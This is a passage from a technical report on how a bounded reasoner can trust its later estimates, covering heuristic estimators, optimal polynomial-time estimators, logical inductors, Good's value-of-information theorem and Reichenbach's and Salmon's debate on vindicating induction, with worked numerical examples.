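The condition on Π₂ rules out judging an estimate in hindsight. Suppose we evaluate the original estimate of 90 using an added argument that the first digit is 5. The new estimate of the sum is 90.5, so the estimated error is 0.5. If X is the first digit, the original estimate of X was 4.5, and the expression has an estimated value of 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. The original estimator didn't have the argument about the first digit, so this nonzero value doesn't count as a failure.

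By a short calculation worked out here, error orthogonality also implies that the estimator expects further arguments to make it more accurate. Let a be the present estimate of Y and b the estimate with more arguments. Then

(Y − a)² = (Y − b)² + 2(Y − b)(b − a) + (b − a)².

If the estimator is linear and takes the algebra into account, error orthogonality makes its estimate of the middle term zero. The estimated fall in its squared error is then its estimate of (b − a)². For one unknown digit, this is the variance of the numbers 0 to 9, or 8.25. The expected squared error at the start of the example is therefore 20 × 8.25 = 165, and the actual squared error is (90 − 78)² = 144.

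### Why exact identities are not enough

These properties hold at finite size by definition, but Christiano and colleagues don't have a satisfactory algorithm that has them. One difficulty is that an estimator might satisfy iterated estimation by using a special case. When asked to estimate G(Y | Π) given the smaller set Π′, it could just return G(Y | Π′). The identity would then hold even if the estimator had learned nothing about its later estimates. They leave open whether this trick still works if the estimator must also be linear and respect proofs. Respecting proofs means that a proof that Y is at least zero should rule out a negative estimate.

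An example worked out for this report shows that a reasoner with prices could use the same trick. If the price of φ is 0.7, the reasoner can also set the price of every sentence of the form "tomorrow's price of φ exceeds i/n" to 0.7. The average of these prices is 0.7, so the self-trust gap is zero, whatever tomorrow's price turns out to be.

Christiano and colleagues therefore also tried an objective test, which compares estimates with the true values over a known distribution of expressions. An estimator f of the true value Y is accurate with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f) × X is zero. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent and have mean zero. The estimator 3c₂ has an average error of zero, and its errors are uncorrelated with its estimates. But its error is 2c₁, which anyone who can see c₁ can predict exactly, so the estimator isn't accurate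 with respect to c₁.

Combining two good estimates accurately can be very hard. One of Christiano and colleagues' test problems is to find the expected product of several correlated normal variables, which is a sum over all the ways to divide the variables into pairs. Two estimators may each add up a different part of this sum, and to combine them by linear regression, we need to know how many terms they share. They prove that counting the shared terms is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They conjecture that no other efficient method gives an exactly accurate combination either.

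An approximate combination does come with a finite bound. Their algorithm samples terms from one estimator and checks how many also belong to the other. To combine m estimators with tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the expected number of samples is at most of order

m² × (m² + ln(1/δ)) / (ε² × σ⁴).

Here σ is small when the estimators nearly duplicate one another. For two estimators with a correlation of 0.5, σ is 0.5, which gives about 55,000 samples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, ignoring constant factors. With a correlation of 0.95, σ is 0.05 and the number of samples rises to about 550 million. In the worst case σ is exponentially small, and σ is hard to estimate in advance.

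Accuracy can also conflict with common sense. Christiano and colleagues combined three estimates of the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products of its entries. The regression that combines them accurately can give a negative answer for a matrix with no negative entries, even though its permanent can't be negative. A more natural combination avoids this but isn't accurate in their sense. Christiano and colleagues also object that the choice of distribution is arbitrary, and conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for their original two properties. They say they have no satisfactory formal version of their principle.

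Even an estimator with both properties might be easy to mislead. Suppose Y is a sum of many positive and negative terms, and an adversary supplies an argument that calculates only the positive ones. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the estimator should detect the selection or report the biased estimate. Iterated estimation doesn't settle this, because it concerns agreement between estimates, not the choice of arguments.

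### Errors averaged over a distribution

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, assumes a known distribution of questions from the start. In her opening example, a car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers ten-to-one odds that the number is composite. About 6% of numbers this size are prime. This one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability to about 22%, so the bet looks favourable. The number is composite (271 × 28,099), but 22% was still a reasonable estimate for someone who could do only a little arithmetic.

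Kosoy considers a distribution of questions for each size k, and measures an estimator by its squared error averaged over that distribution. A polynomial-time estimator P is *optimal* if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

average error of P ≤ average error of Q + ε(k),

where ε(k) eventually becomes smaller than 1 divided by any polynomial in k. The error of P itself need not become small. If no fast program can do better than a coin toss, an estimator that always answers 0.5 is optimal, with a squared error of 0.25.

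The term ε(k) may differ for each rival, and the definition constrains it only for large k. So P remains optimal even if we replace all its answers for sizes up to a million with nonsense. The ruined prices of a logical inductor show the same weakness. Optimality alone therefore implies nothing about questions of any particular size.

Another version of the definition makes the rate explicit. It has a second parameter K, which controls the running time, and requires the excess error to be at most M/(K + 1). If M is 5, then K = 999 gives an excess of at most 0.005. But M may depend on the rival, and the definition doesn't give its value.

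Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. For example, if an estimator answers between 0.2 and 0.3 on a substantial share of the questions, the fraction of those questions with a positive answer is also between 0.2 and 0.3, up to a small error. Kosoy derives this calibration from a property similar to error orthogonality: an optimal estimator's errors have almost no correlation with anything a fast program can calculate. If they did, adding a small multiple of that calculation to the estimates would make them more accurate.

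The paper's overview doesn't discuss an estimator's beliefs about its later estimates, but a form of reflection follows from this property, as this report derives here. Let f be the true answer, P a fast estimator and R a slower one. Suppose that for every fast test S, the averages of (P − f) × S and (R − f) × S are both at most 0.01 in absolute value. Subtracting one average from the other cancels f, so the average of (P − R) × S is at most 0.02 in absolute value.

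P is therefore a nearly unbiased estimate of the slower program R's answers on any subset of questions that a fast program can select. Up to this error, the best fast estimate of R's answer is also the best fast estimate of the truth. If R's errors are also uncorrelated with the difference between P and R, then R's average squared error is lower than P's by the average of (P − R)². This trust in R is warranted because the calculation uses the true answers, not the reasoner's opinion of them. However, it only concerns averages over the distribution, not whether R will be right about a particular question.

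### A usable number from solved examples

Some optimal estimators need *advice*, a short string supplied from outside that depends on the size of the question. Kosoy proves that, under one of her definitions, every problem of this kind has an optimal estimator if enough advice is allowed. The advice specifies the best program of a given length, so the proof doesn't provide a way to find that program.

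A more practical construction applies when we can generate random questions together with their answers, or with unbiased estimates of them. For example, factoring a large number may be hard, but we can multiply two random primes and record both, which gives us as many solved questions about the smaller factor as we like. Kosoy's estimator runs every program up to some length l on l⁴ solved examples, stops each run after a fixed time, and uses the program with the smallest total squared error.

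This does allow a bound at a finite size, which is calculated here. There are about 2.1 million programs of at most 20 bits, and 20⁴ = 160,000 examples. Suppose the examples are independent, their answers are exact, and all answers and estimates lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, then gives a 99% chance that every program's measured error is within 0.008 of its true average error. In that case, the chosen program's average error is within 0.016 of that of the best program on the list. Its measured error also directly estimates its average error on further questions from the same distribution.

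The reasoner needs about 340 billion program runs to reach this figure. Few interesting programs fit into 20 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of programs to try. The bound also fails if the real questions come from a different source, such as an examiner who selects hard ones.

Kosoy deliberately sets aside questions such as whether an odd perfect number exists. Nobody knows how long a bet on that question would take to settle, whereas a bet on the number plate can be settled within a known time. A logical inductor has to assign a probability in both cases.

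### Models of only part of the world

An environment can have simple regularities even if it is too complicated for a reasoner to model as a whole. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives the example of a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it, while the other bits may follow any pattern. An *incomplete model* specifies the regularity and leaves the rest open. Formally, it is a convex set of probability distributions over all possible futures. Another example is a sensor that outputs one of three values at random 30% of the time. Each value then has a probability of at least 10%, whatever the sensor is measuring.

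Kosoy's theorem states that, for any countable set of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model in the set that the environment satisfies. This holds even if the environment's outcomes depend on the forecasts. In the repeated-bits example, the forecaster's probability of a match tends to 1, both for the next pair and for a pair any fixed number of steps ahead.

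The proof adapts the method behind logical inductors, with gamblers replacing the traders. For each incomplete model, some gamblers use strategies that would make money if the model were true and the forecasts kept violating it. Since no gambler can make an unlimited profit, the violations must die out.

The theorem gives no rate for this convergence. Kosoy does not consider computational complexity, and she proves that suitable forecasts exist but gives no fast way to find them. She presents the theorem as an analogue of the merging of opinions in Bayesian inference, where forecasts come to agree as evidence accumulates, though the convergence she proves is weaker.

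Because the gamblers' profits are limited, we can still bound the number of mistakes in simple cases. In an example worked out for this report, one gambler bets on the repeated bits. It buys a ticket that pays $1 on a match when the forecast is below 0.9, and gradually reduces its order to nothing as the forecast rises from 0.9 to 0.95. Every pair matches, so the gambler never loses, and it gains at least ten cents each time the forecast is below 0.9. If the construction limits its total profit to $5, there can be at most 50 such forecasts. To calculate this bound, we need to know the profit limit for this particular gambler.

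The theorem implies self-trust only for the features that a model describes. Today's forecast and later ones all come to assign probability near 1 to a match, so they agree in the limit. For the bits that the model leaves open, the theorem doesn't require today's forecast to agree with the expected later one. Each forecast is a full probability distribution, so it obeys the tower rule internally, but the forecaster doesn't have to form its next forecast by conditioning the present one on what it sees.

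### Does the reasoner get a number it can use today?

Suppose a reasoner has to decide today whether to rely on an answer that it will reach only after much more work. The four accounts offer it different things:

| Account | What the reasoner can trust | Number available today | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded consistency proofs | Each later proof of a checkable claim, up to a stated length | Yes, the length | A long proof, and prior trust in the axioms |
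| Heuristic estimators | Agreement between present and later estimates | A gap of exactly zero, but no bound on the error | No satisfactory algorithm yet |
| Optimal polynomial-time estimators | Average accuracy over a known distribution | Yes, if solved examples are available; otherwise only a limit or an unknown constant | A search through all short programs |
| Incomplete models | Forecasts of the features that a true model describes | No date; a mistake bound if the gambler's maximum profit is known | No efficient method given |

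Only the consistency proof covers an individual answer, and only if the reasoner will have a proof of that answer. If the reasoner will have only a probability, the best available figure is an average error over similar questions, and the reasoner needs some reason to think its question is typical of them.

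## Should an agent wait for its later beliefs or act on its present ones?

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that an ideal Bayesian never expects to lose by looking at free information before deciding. The proof relies on the reflection principle. A bounded reasoner satisfies that principle only approximately, so it may expect to lose something by waiting. It can quantify that loss if it can quantify how far it departs from the principle.

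### Good's theorem

Suppose the detective must either charge Miss Scarlet or release her. Charging her is worth 1 if she is guilty and 0 if she is innocent, and releasing her is worth the reverse. The detective's credence in her guilt is 0.30, so the best choice today is to release her, with an expected value of 0.70. After the laboratory report, the credence will be either 0.9 or 0.1. The detective will then charge her if it is 0.9 and release her if it is 0.1, with an expected value of 0.9 either way. Waiting for a free report therefore adds 0.20.

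In general, let Uⱼ be the utility of option j, and let e range over the possible pieces of evidence. Then

value of choosing now = maxⱼ Σₑ P(e) × E[Uⱼ | e],

value of choosing later = Σₑ P(e) × maxⱼ E[Uⱼ | e].

The later value can't be smaller, because an agent that waits can pick a different option for each e, while an agent that chooses now must pick one option for every e.

Both lines use reflection. Calculating the value of choosing now requires only the tower rule, by which the detective's present credence matches the later one on average. Calculating the value of choosing later requires agreement case by case, so that in the cases where the later credence is 0.9, today's detective also values the charge at 0.9.

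An agent can expect its later credence to match its present one on average and still do worse by waiting, as a variation worked out for this report shows. Suppose the detective suspects the laboratory of planting evidence, and now thinks Miss Scarlet has a 20% chance of being guilty if the report is positive and a one-in-three chance if it is negative. The detective also expects to forget this suspicion and move to 0.9 after a positive report or 0.1 after a negative one, as before. The later credence still averages 0.30, so the self-trust gap is zero. But waiting is now worth only 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.55, while releasing her today is worth 0.70, so the detective should release her today.

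Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that the theorem needs very little besides the case-by-case form of reflection. The agent doesn't have to be able to describe its evidence, or even have any. It may just think about a subject and hope for insight. Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in two unpublished pages in the 1920s. Graves (1989) points out that Good asked whether to use evidence one already has, while the question of getting evidence later also involves the agent's future self.

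*Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) shows a partial converse for finite probability spaces. If a learning process doesn't foreseeably lead to harmful decisions, then a martingale principle follows. According to *Superconditioning* (2024), a shift from a prior to a set of posteriors can be modelled as conditioning exactly when a general form of reflection connects them. So for an agent with coherent probabilities, expecting no harm from further thought is roughly equivalent to satisfying reflection. This equivalence doesn't cover a reasoner that hasn't yet computed a digit of pi, because its probabilities aren't coherent.

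Even ideal Bayesians can lose by waiting if waiting affects the options. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a choice between a black box and a white box. If a reliable predictor foresaw that you would first look out of the window, she put $1 in the black box. Otherwise she put $2 in the white one. You think the two cases are equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you will become confident that she foresaw it and take the black box, which is worth 50 cents on average by your present beliefs. Schwarz assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about. In a simpler case, reading a plot summary of a crime novel would make you enjoy the novel less.

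### An approximate version

The derivation below, worked out for this report, allows small gaps in reflection instead of assuming that reflection is exact. On day n an agent has m options with utilities U₁, …, Uₘ between 0 and 1. It can choose now or wait until a fixed later day. Let qⱼ be the expectation of Uⱼ that it will hold on that later day.

The later choice has to be soft for the same reason that the conditions in the self-trust theorem do. The agent drops every option whose expectation is δ or more below the best one's, weights each remaining option in proportion to how far it is above that cutoff, and picks one at random with these weights. With δ = 0.01 and later expectations of 0.700, 0.696 and 0.500, the weights are 0.625, 0.375 and 0. The agent loses at most δ compared with always picking the best option.

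Write wⱼ for the weight of option j, and number the options so that the first looks best today. Assume that

Eₙ[wⱼ × Uⱼ] ≥ Eₙ[wⱼ × qⱼ] − ε for every option j, and

Eₙ[q₁] ≥ Eₙ[U₁] − ε.

The value of waiting, by the agent's present lights, is Eₙ[Σ wⱼUⱼ]. Then

Eₙ[Σ wⱼUⱼ] ≥ Eₙ[Σ wⱼqⱼ] − mε

≥ Eₙ[q₁] − δ − mε

≥ Eₙ[U₁] − δ − (m + 1)ε.

The first line follows from the m weighted gaps. The second holds because the soft choice's later expectation is within δ of the best option's, so it is at least q₁ − δ. The last line follows from the gap for today's best option.

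With three options and ε = 0.02, the agent expects to lose at most 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 by waiting, plus δ and any loss from the delay itself. If δ is 0.01 and the delay reduces the payoff by 0.03, the total is 0.12. The bound gets weaker as the number of options grows. With 49 options and the same ε, it allows a loss of 1, which is too large to exclude any possible loss.

This is only the worst case, and waiting often brings a gain. The same derivation shows that waiting is worth at least the present expectation of the best later qⱼ, minus δ and mε. In the honest laboratory case that expectation is 0.9. If the detective's weighted gaps are at most 0.02, waiting is worth at least 0.86 − δ, against 0.70 for releasing her today. Losing 0.05 to the delay wouldn't change the decision. With gaps of 0.1 the bound drops to 0.70 − δ even if the delay loses nothing, so it no longer shows that waiting is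 better. When the detective suspects the laboratory, both weighted gaps are 0.175, and 0.9 − 2 × 0.175 equals the 0.55 found above.

The derivation also assumes that the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, and that a quantity provably at least as large as another has at least as large an expectation. Logical inductors satisfy these coherence conditions only in the limit. If the first two lines of the derivation can each be off by another 0.01, the bound on the loss grows by 0.02. Finally, the agent must be sure that it will follow the soft rule, and waiting must not change what the options are worth.

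Garrabrant and colleagues prove that each weighted gap tends to zero, for suitable sequences of decisions and weights that vary continuously with the later prices. So in the limit, a logical inductor doesn't expect to lose more than δ by waiting, apart from any loss caused by the delay itself.

### When the agent knows only the limit

If the agent knows only that ε tends to zero, it cannot get a number from the bound for today's decision. With three options, the bound is vacuous whenever ε is 0.25 or more. The agent can compute today's gaps, but it could then compute the value of waiting directly from the same prices, and those prices may be defaults.

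The asymptotic guarantee is more useful to someone who writes a rule in advance, such as "wait a day whenever waiting loses less than 0.01". From some day onward, following the rule never has an expected loss above, say, 0.02, but before that day it may lose nearly everything each time.

Small gaps between one day's estimate and the next can add up to a large gap over a long wait. If an agent expects each day's estimate to be 0.02 higher than the one before, the gap over thirty days may be 0.60. The agent therefore has to measure the gap between its present estimate and its estimate on the day it will choose.

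Waiting repeatedly can also keep an agent from ever acting. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and can postpone its decision for any finite time. Suppose acting on day t is worth 1 − 1/(t + 1). Waiting one more day is always better than acting today, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Good's theorem doesn't support this policy, because its proof assumes that a choice follows the information. Skyrms concludes that an agent must evaluate a whole plan for deliberating, including when to stop, and he suggests a time limit with a default choice as one way to guarantee a decision.

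If each day of delay in this example carries a penalty of 0.01, the agent should act on day 9, because waiting another day would add only 1/110. To work that out, the agent needs to know how quickly further thought improves its choice. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) observes that the theory of logical inductors provides no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks.

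### Options that the agent never tries

So far the utilities of the options have been fixed quantities that the agent is uncertain about. An agent that acts on an inductor's prices has a further difficulty, because it observes only the outcome of the option it chose.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) describes an agent that takes either $5 or $10 and whose utility is the amount divided by ten. Each day, the agent compares the inductor's expected utility conditional on each choice and picks the choice with the higher value. For some logical inductors, this agent settles on $5 forever.

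An agent may keep taking $5 over $10 because its inductor contains a very rich trader that bets that taking $10 would yield nothing. These bets are conditional, so the market cancels them if the agent doesn't take the $10. The same trader bets, correctly, that taking $5 yields 0.5. The agent therefore takes the $5, and the trader loses no money on its false bets and can repeat them the next day. Waiting doesn't correct the error, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never gets evidence of what it yields. The self-trust gap doesn't reveal the error either, because the belief never changes.

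One repair is to make the agent explore. Whenever the price of "I take $10" is below some small ε, it takes the $10, and likewise for the $5. It then learns what each option pays and takes the $10 on all but a fraction of about ε of days. Garrabrant notes that this is dangerous if some options are disastrous. A reply under his post suggests repairing this example differently, by keeping prices consistent with propositional logic and giving every sentence already proved probability 1.

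Exploration can also lead an agent to a worse policy. Suppose the utility is the amount taken plus 100 times the inductor's price for "I take $5", all divided by 1,000. An agent that reliably takes $5 gets 105/1,000 = 0.105. If it explores by taking $10 one day, that day's price is still close to 1, so it gets about 0.110 and concludes that taking $10 is better. As it takes $10 more often, the price falls, and it ends up with little more than 0.010.

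Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns knowledge that makes an agent's choices worse. Suppose a bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent sees the bit before choosing between $5 and $10, but a powerful predictor doesn't see it. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent would take $5 if the bit were 0. The best plan is to take $10 if the bit is 1 and $5 if it is 0. On the same scale, this plan yields 0.110 if the bit is 1 and 0.005 if it is 0, an average of 0.0575.

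The agent doesn't follow this plan once it has seen the bit. If the bit is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done with a 0. If the bit is 0, it has no extra reward to gain. It takes $10 in both cases and gets 0.010. An agent that hasn't yet seen the bit would therefore give up some reward to bind itself to the plan. Good's theorem fails here because the reward depends on the predictor's view of how the agent uses its information. Garrabrant compares this to poker, and to people who maintain plausible deniability, even when this puts them at a disadvantage, so that nobody can tell whether they have a secret.

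### Choosing a policy early

An ideal Bayesian could solve this problem by using its prior to choose a whole plan. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its later prices don't follow from its early ones by conditioning. Demski (2017) proposes a substitute in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent runs the inductor to some early day k and uses that day's prices to choose a *policy*, a program that takes the prices of a later day n and returns an action. Then it runs the inductor to day n and takes the action the policy returns.

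The agent chooses the policy before it knows the bit, but the policy can still use the bit, so the early prices can favour the plan worth 0.0575. Exploration solves the $5 and $10 problem. The list of candidate policies may grow only slowly, because if it grows too fast, the policy with the highest estimated value is likely to be one that the early prices overvalue.

Policy selection also helps against a predictor with less computing time than the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects the agent to also take an open box containing $1,000. An agent that can calculate the prediction before choosing has no reason to leave the $1,000, so the predictor learns to expect it to take both boxes and leaves the closed box empty. If the agent instead chooses its policy early enough for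 her to simulate the choice, it does best by committing to take only the closed box.

Choosing k is difficult. If k is too early, the prices are still chaotic and the agent may commit to a foolish policy, but if k is too late, the prices already reflect the bit or the prediction and the agent loses the benefit of choosing early. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" and gives no principled way to find the right day.

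Calculations made for this report show how long caution can delay sensible action. Suppose k is the base-2 logarithm of n. If the prices that matter become sensible on day 20, the agent's actions are sensible only from about day 1,000,000. If those prices take until day 40, the actions are sensible only from about day 1.1 trillion. In this second case, if the bit is a fact about pi that the inductor works out by day 30, no choice of k succeeds, because the agent already knows the bit by the time it can compare policies properly. The agent cannot tell which case it is in without a date by which the prices converge.

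In the comments, Richard Ngo asks whether an agent could decide on an even earlier day how to use day k. Another commenter replies that adding stages doesn't remove the trade-off, because the agent must already know which information to ignore, and that takes either a lot of thought or luck. The commenter adds that some ways of choosing k may still work well in our particular world.

Demski also expects policy selection to fail on the Troll Bridge problem, however slowly k grows. In this problem, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as part of its exploration, but crossing for any other reason is safe. Once the agent has thought for long enough, it can seemingly use an argument based on Löb's theorem to prove that crossing is bad. It would then cross only when exploring, so its early choices would be better than its later ones. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and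 one commenter doubts it.

Once the agent has chosen a policy, it is committed to it, even if further thought would have suggested a better one. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the related question of when an agent keeps its properties over time. They sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of *updateless* decision theory, in which an agent uses its initial beliefs to choose how it will respond to whatever it learns later. For agents that do update their beliefs, the MATS page *Abram Demski*, which describes research projects for trainees in AI safety, proposes using logical inductors as the model and studying when one should trust another.

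### Learning which advice to follow

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets out a different standard, which applies directly to choices. The agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. The theory doesn't assign rewards to options the agent didn't take.

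Advice comes from *hypotheses*. These are programs that recommend an option in each round and attach a promised reward to it. The standard has two requirements:

- The agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average, in the limit.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the running total of rewards minus promises in those tests must fall without limit.

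The agent may therefore turn down an attractive promised reward forever only if the hypothesis has a bad record. In the $5 and $10 problem, following the hypothesis "take $10 and expect 1" always yields the promised reward, so the agent's average reward must approach 1. The rich trader's trick fails here because the agent has to test the advice.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the standard with bets on pi. In round t, the agent can take a sure payment x or the value of the 2ᵗth binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. A hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises x always delivers x, so the agent's estimate can be below x only finitely often. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict these digits, it can't pick rounds where the digit is 0 to test this hypothesis, so following the recommendation earns 0.5 on average, more than promised.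 The agent's estimate must therefore end up at least x and at least about 0.5. Its rewards must also match its estimates on average, so in nearly all rounds it must take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above 0.5.

The theorems are asymptotic and concern averages. Oesterheld and colleagues stress that an agent covered by them need not bet at even odds on binary digits of pi from the start. They think no theory could specify how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or what odds to offer on Goldbach's conjecture.

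Their construction does contain definite numbers, however. In each round, the hypotheses bid in an auction, each offering the reward it promises or all its wealth, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and takes the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(t × i²) in round t for the ith hypothesis on the list. No hypothesis can go into debt, so the total by which the agent overestimates its rewards cannot exceed the total allowance paid out. Over a million rounds, these allowances add up to about 24, so the agent overestimates by at most about 0.000024 per round on average.

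A bound on overestimation alone is worth little, since an agent that always estimates zero would satisfy it. But for advice that is always exactly right, the construction also gives a date, by a calculation worked out here. Suppose one option always pays 0.6, and the third hypothesis on the list recommends it and promises 0.6. Its allowances add up to 0.6 after 124 rounds. From then on it can always bid 0.6, because whenever it wins it gets back what it paid. The agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.6 in every later round, and over a million rounds its total reward is at least

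0.6 × 999,876 − 24 ≈ 599,900.

Anyone can calculate this date before the first round, but it depends heavily on the hypothesis's place in the list. If the hypothesis is tenth, its allowances reach 0.6 only after about 6 × 10²⁵ rounds. For advice that is right only on average, such as advice to bet on digits of pi, the date also depends on how the tests turn out.

The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. But it tests them by acting on their advice, so bad advice has real consequences. The theory also assumes that each reward arrives before the next decision and that the agent aims only for the current round's reward, so it doesn't directly cover a choice between acting now and waiting a long time.

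### Choosing what to think about

A logical inductor works through its traders and theorems in a fixed order, and the agent can't direct it to work on the question at hand, as a person who postpones a decision usually would. Waiting until day 1,000 may therefore improve a vast number of prices but hardly change the one the decision depends on. Garrabrant and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their algorithm, which they say does not "think about what to think about", and they leave the problem open.

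The agent can direct part of the process, by an argument worked out here. The standard algorithm works with any computable deductive process, and on day n it uses only what that process has produced so far. So the agent's earlier prices can determine which theorems the prover tries next, as long as the prover also continues with its usual list. An agent deciding whether to rely on a particular calculation can run it first and add the result to the deductive process, and the inductor is still a logical inductor relative to that process. But this speeds up only proofs and calculations. An inductor arrives at good probabilities for questions it can't yet settle through traders that detect patterns in the relevant sentences, and changing the order of proofs doesn't make them do this any sooner.

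The agent would also have to decide which calculation is worth running, so it would need to estimate how much the result would improve its choice. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* recounts that I. J. Good called this kind of reasoning "type II" rationality and distinguished it from the perfect rationality of an agent that can think without using time or other resources. If the agent takes its estimate from its inductor's present prices, it relies on the same unsettled beliefs that made it consider waiting.

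## Is a guarantee that holds only eventually worth having?

Long before anyone defined a logical inductor, philosophers debated whether it is reasonable to use induction, which infers from observed cases to unobserved ones, if we can prove only that it works in the long run.

### Reichenbach's vindication

Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's conclusion that nobody can show induction to be reliable without already assuming that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, but he argued that no other method can do better. Briesen's *In Defence of Science* explains the argument with an example in which 800 of 1,000 people who ate death cap mushrooms died. The *straight rule* takes the observed frequency, 80%, as its estimate of the limiting frequency, which is the value that the observed frequency eventually stays close to. The straight rule is certain to find this limit in the long run if it exists,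 and Reichenbach thought that no other method succeeds if it doesn't, so we may gain by using the straight rule and lose nothing.

Briesen thinks the last step is false. Even if deaths have no limiting frequency, a soothsayer might correctly predict who will die. Reichenbach replied that the soothsayer's successes would then have a limiting frequency, which the straight rule could find. But he didn't explain how this would justify using the rule on mushrooms.

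A logical inductor deals with soothsayers more directly, by an argument worked out in this report. If the soothsayer's method is a fast program, a trader can run it and bet on its predictions, so the prices eventually leave that trader no lasting profit. The argument works without limiting frequencies, but only if the method is fast, since the inductor never matches the examiner's slow program on the day of the question. A vindication of logical inductors can therefore show only that they eventually correct any persistent error that a fast method could exploit.

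Reichenbach also overlooks the option of making no prediction. If the relative frequency has no limit, someone who suspends judgement avoids the false beliefs that the straight rule would produce. Briesen thinks the only answer is probably that people have to make predictions to survive. In that case the vindication is addressed to people who have to act, but it guarantees nothing about any particular action.

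### The comparison with Solomonoff's predictor

Garrabrant and colleagues say they do not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare their algorithm with Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and adjusts the weights by Bayesian inference. No computer can run this predictor, but its basic approach of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that practical methods for reasoning about logic will be related to logical inductors as these common methods are to Solomonoff's predictor. They also expect that logical inductors can already replace ideal Bayesians in formal models in economics and game theory.

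Solomonoff's predictor has a definite mistake bound as well as a guarantee in the limit. Suppose a 20-bit program generates the sequence, and the predictor initially gives that program 2⁻²⁰ of the total weight. Each time the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability of 0.9 or less, the program's share of the weight grows by a factor of at least 1/0.9. The share can't exceed 1, so this happens at most 131 times. A defence of logical inductors by analogy with this predictor is stronger if they have a mistake bound too.

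The limit theorem also helps show how much self-trust a reasoner can consistently have, which was unclear because Löb's theorem prevents a reasoner from endorsing all its future proofs. A logical inductor comes to trust its later probabilities, in the soft form, even for sentences that refer to those probabilities. However slowly it converges, this one example shows that such trust is possible. Garrabrant and colleagues expect inductors to help researchers study which reasoning systems can achieve which forms of self-trust.

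### Salmon's problem of the short run

The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that a guarantee about the long run doesn't help us choose a method now. Suppose a rival to the straight rule puts the death rate from death caps at 1% until a million people have eaten them, and then copies the straight rule. The two rules always have the same limit, so Reichenbach's argument supports both equally. But someone deciding today whether to eat a death cap would get an 80% chance of death from the straight rule and 1% from its rival.

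The straight rule has infinitely many rivals that converge to the same limit, because we can add to it any function that tends to zero. Logical inductors have the same problem, since changing the prices on any finite number of days produces another logical inductor.

Briesen doesn't find the dependence on the long run devastating. If a limit exists, the straight rule will converge to it, and he thinks our ignorance of when this will happen reflects the open-endedness of science. But this defends the 1% rule just as well. Reichenbach responded by introducing a "practical limit", one that a series reaches within a number of observations people can actually make. That would help the person with the mushroom, but it assumes something about how quickly the world's frequencies settle, and Reichenbach's argument was meant to avoid such assumptions.

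### Choosing the simplest rule

Reichenbach and Briesen also prefer the straight rule because it is simpler than its rivals, which succeed only by approaching it. But the simplest rule is not always the most accurate in the short run. After one toss of a fair coin, the straight rule estimates the chance of heads as either 0 or 1, so it is wrong by 0.5. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary observation of each outcome, estimates 1/3 or 2/3, so it is wrong by only about 0.17. If the coin always lands heads, however, the straight rule is right after one toss, while Laplace's rule estimates 2/3.

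In *On Vindicating Induction*, Salmon himself tried to single out the straight rule by other means, arguing that its rivals lead to contradictions under two kinds of condition. Normalizing conditions require, for example, that the estimates for a complete set of exclusive outcomes add up to 1. Linguistic invariance requires that estimates don't depend on vocabulary. Laplace's rule violates the second condition. If 3 of 10 balls are red, it estimates the frequency of red as 4/12 when we distinguish only red from not red, but as 4/13 when we distinguish red, blue and green.

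In *Salmon's Vindication*, Hacking raised difficulties for Salmon's claim, including that a rule can depend on the order of the observations. We can illustrate this with a rule that uses only the more recent half of them. Its estimates add up to 1, don't depend on vocabulary, and have the same limit as those of the straight rule. If 500 people die after eating the mushroom and the next 500 survive, the straight rule estimates a death rate of 50% and this rule estimates zero. We can exclude this rule by requiring that order not matter, but whether order matters depends on the mushrooms and the people who eat them. If the poison is disappearing from the species, the rule that uses recent observations is better.

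### The dispute over the logical induction criterion

Critics made a similar objection to logical inductors in the discussion under *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*. IAFF User 240, who wrote the criticisms, argues that the criterion only distinguishes traders who can make unlimited profits from those who can't, and ignores how soon the prices remove an opportunity for profit.

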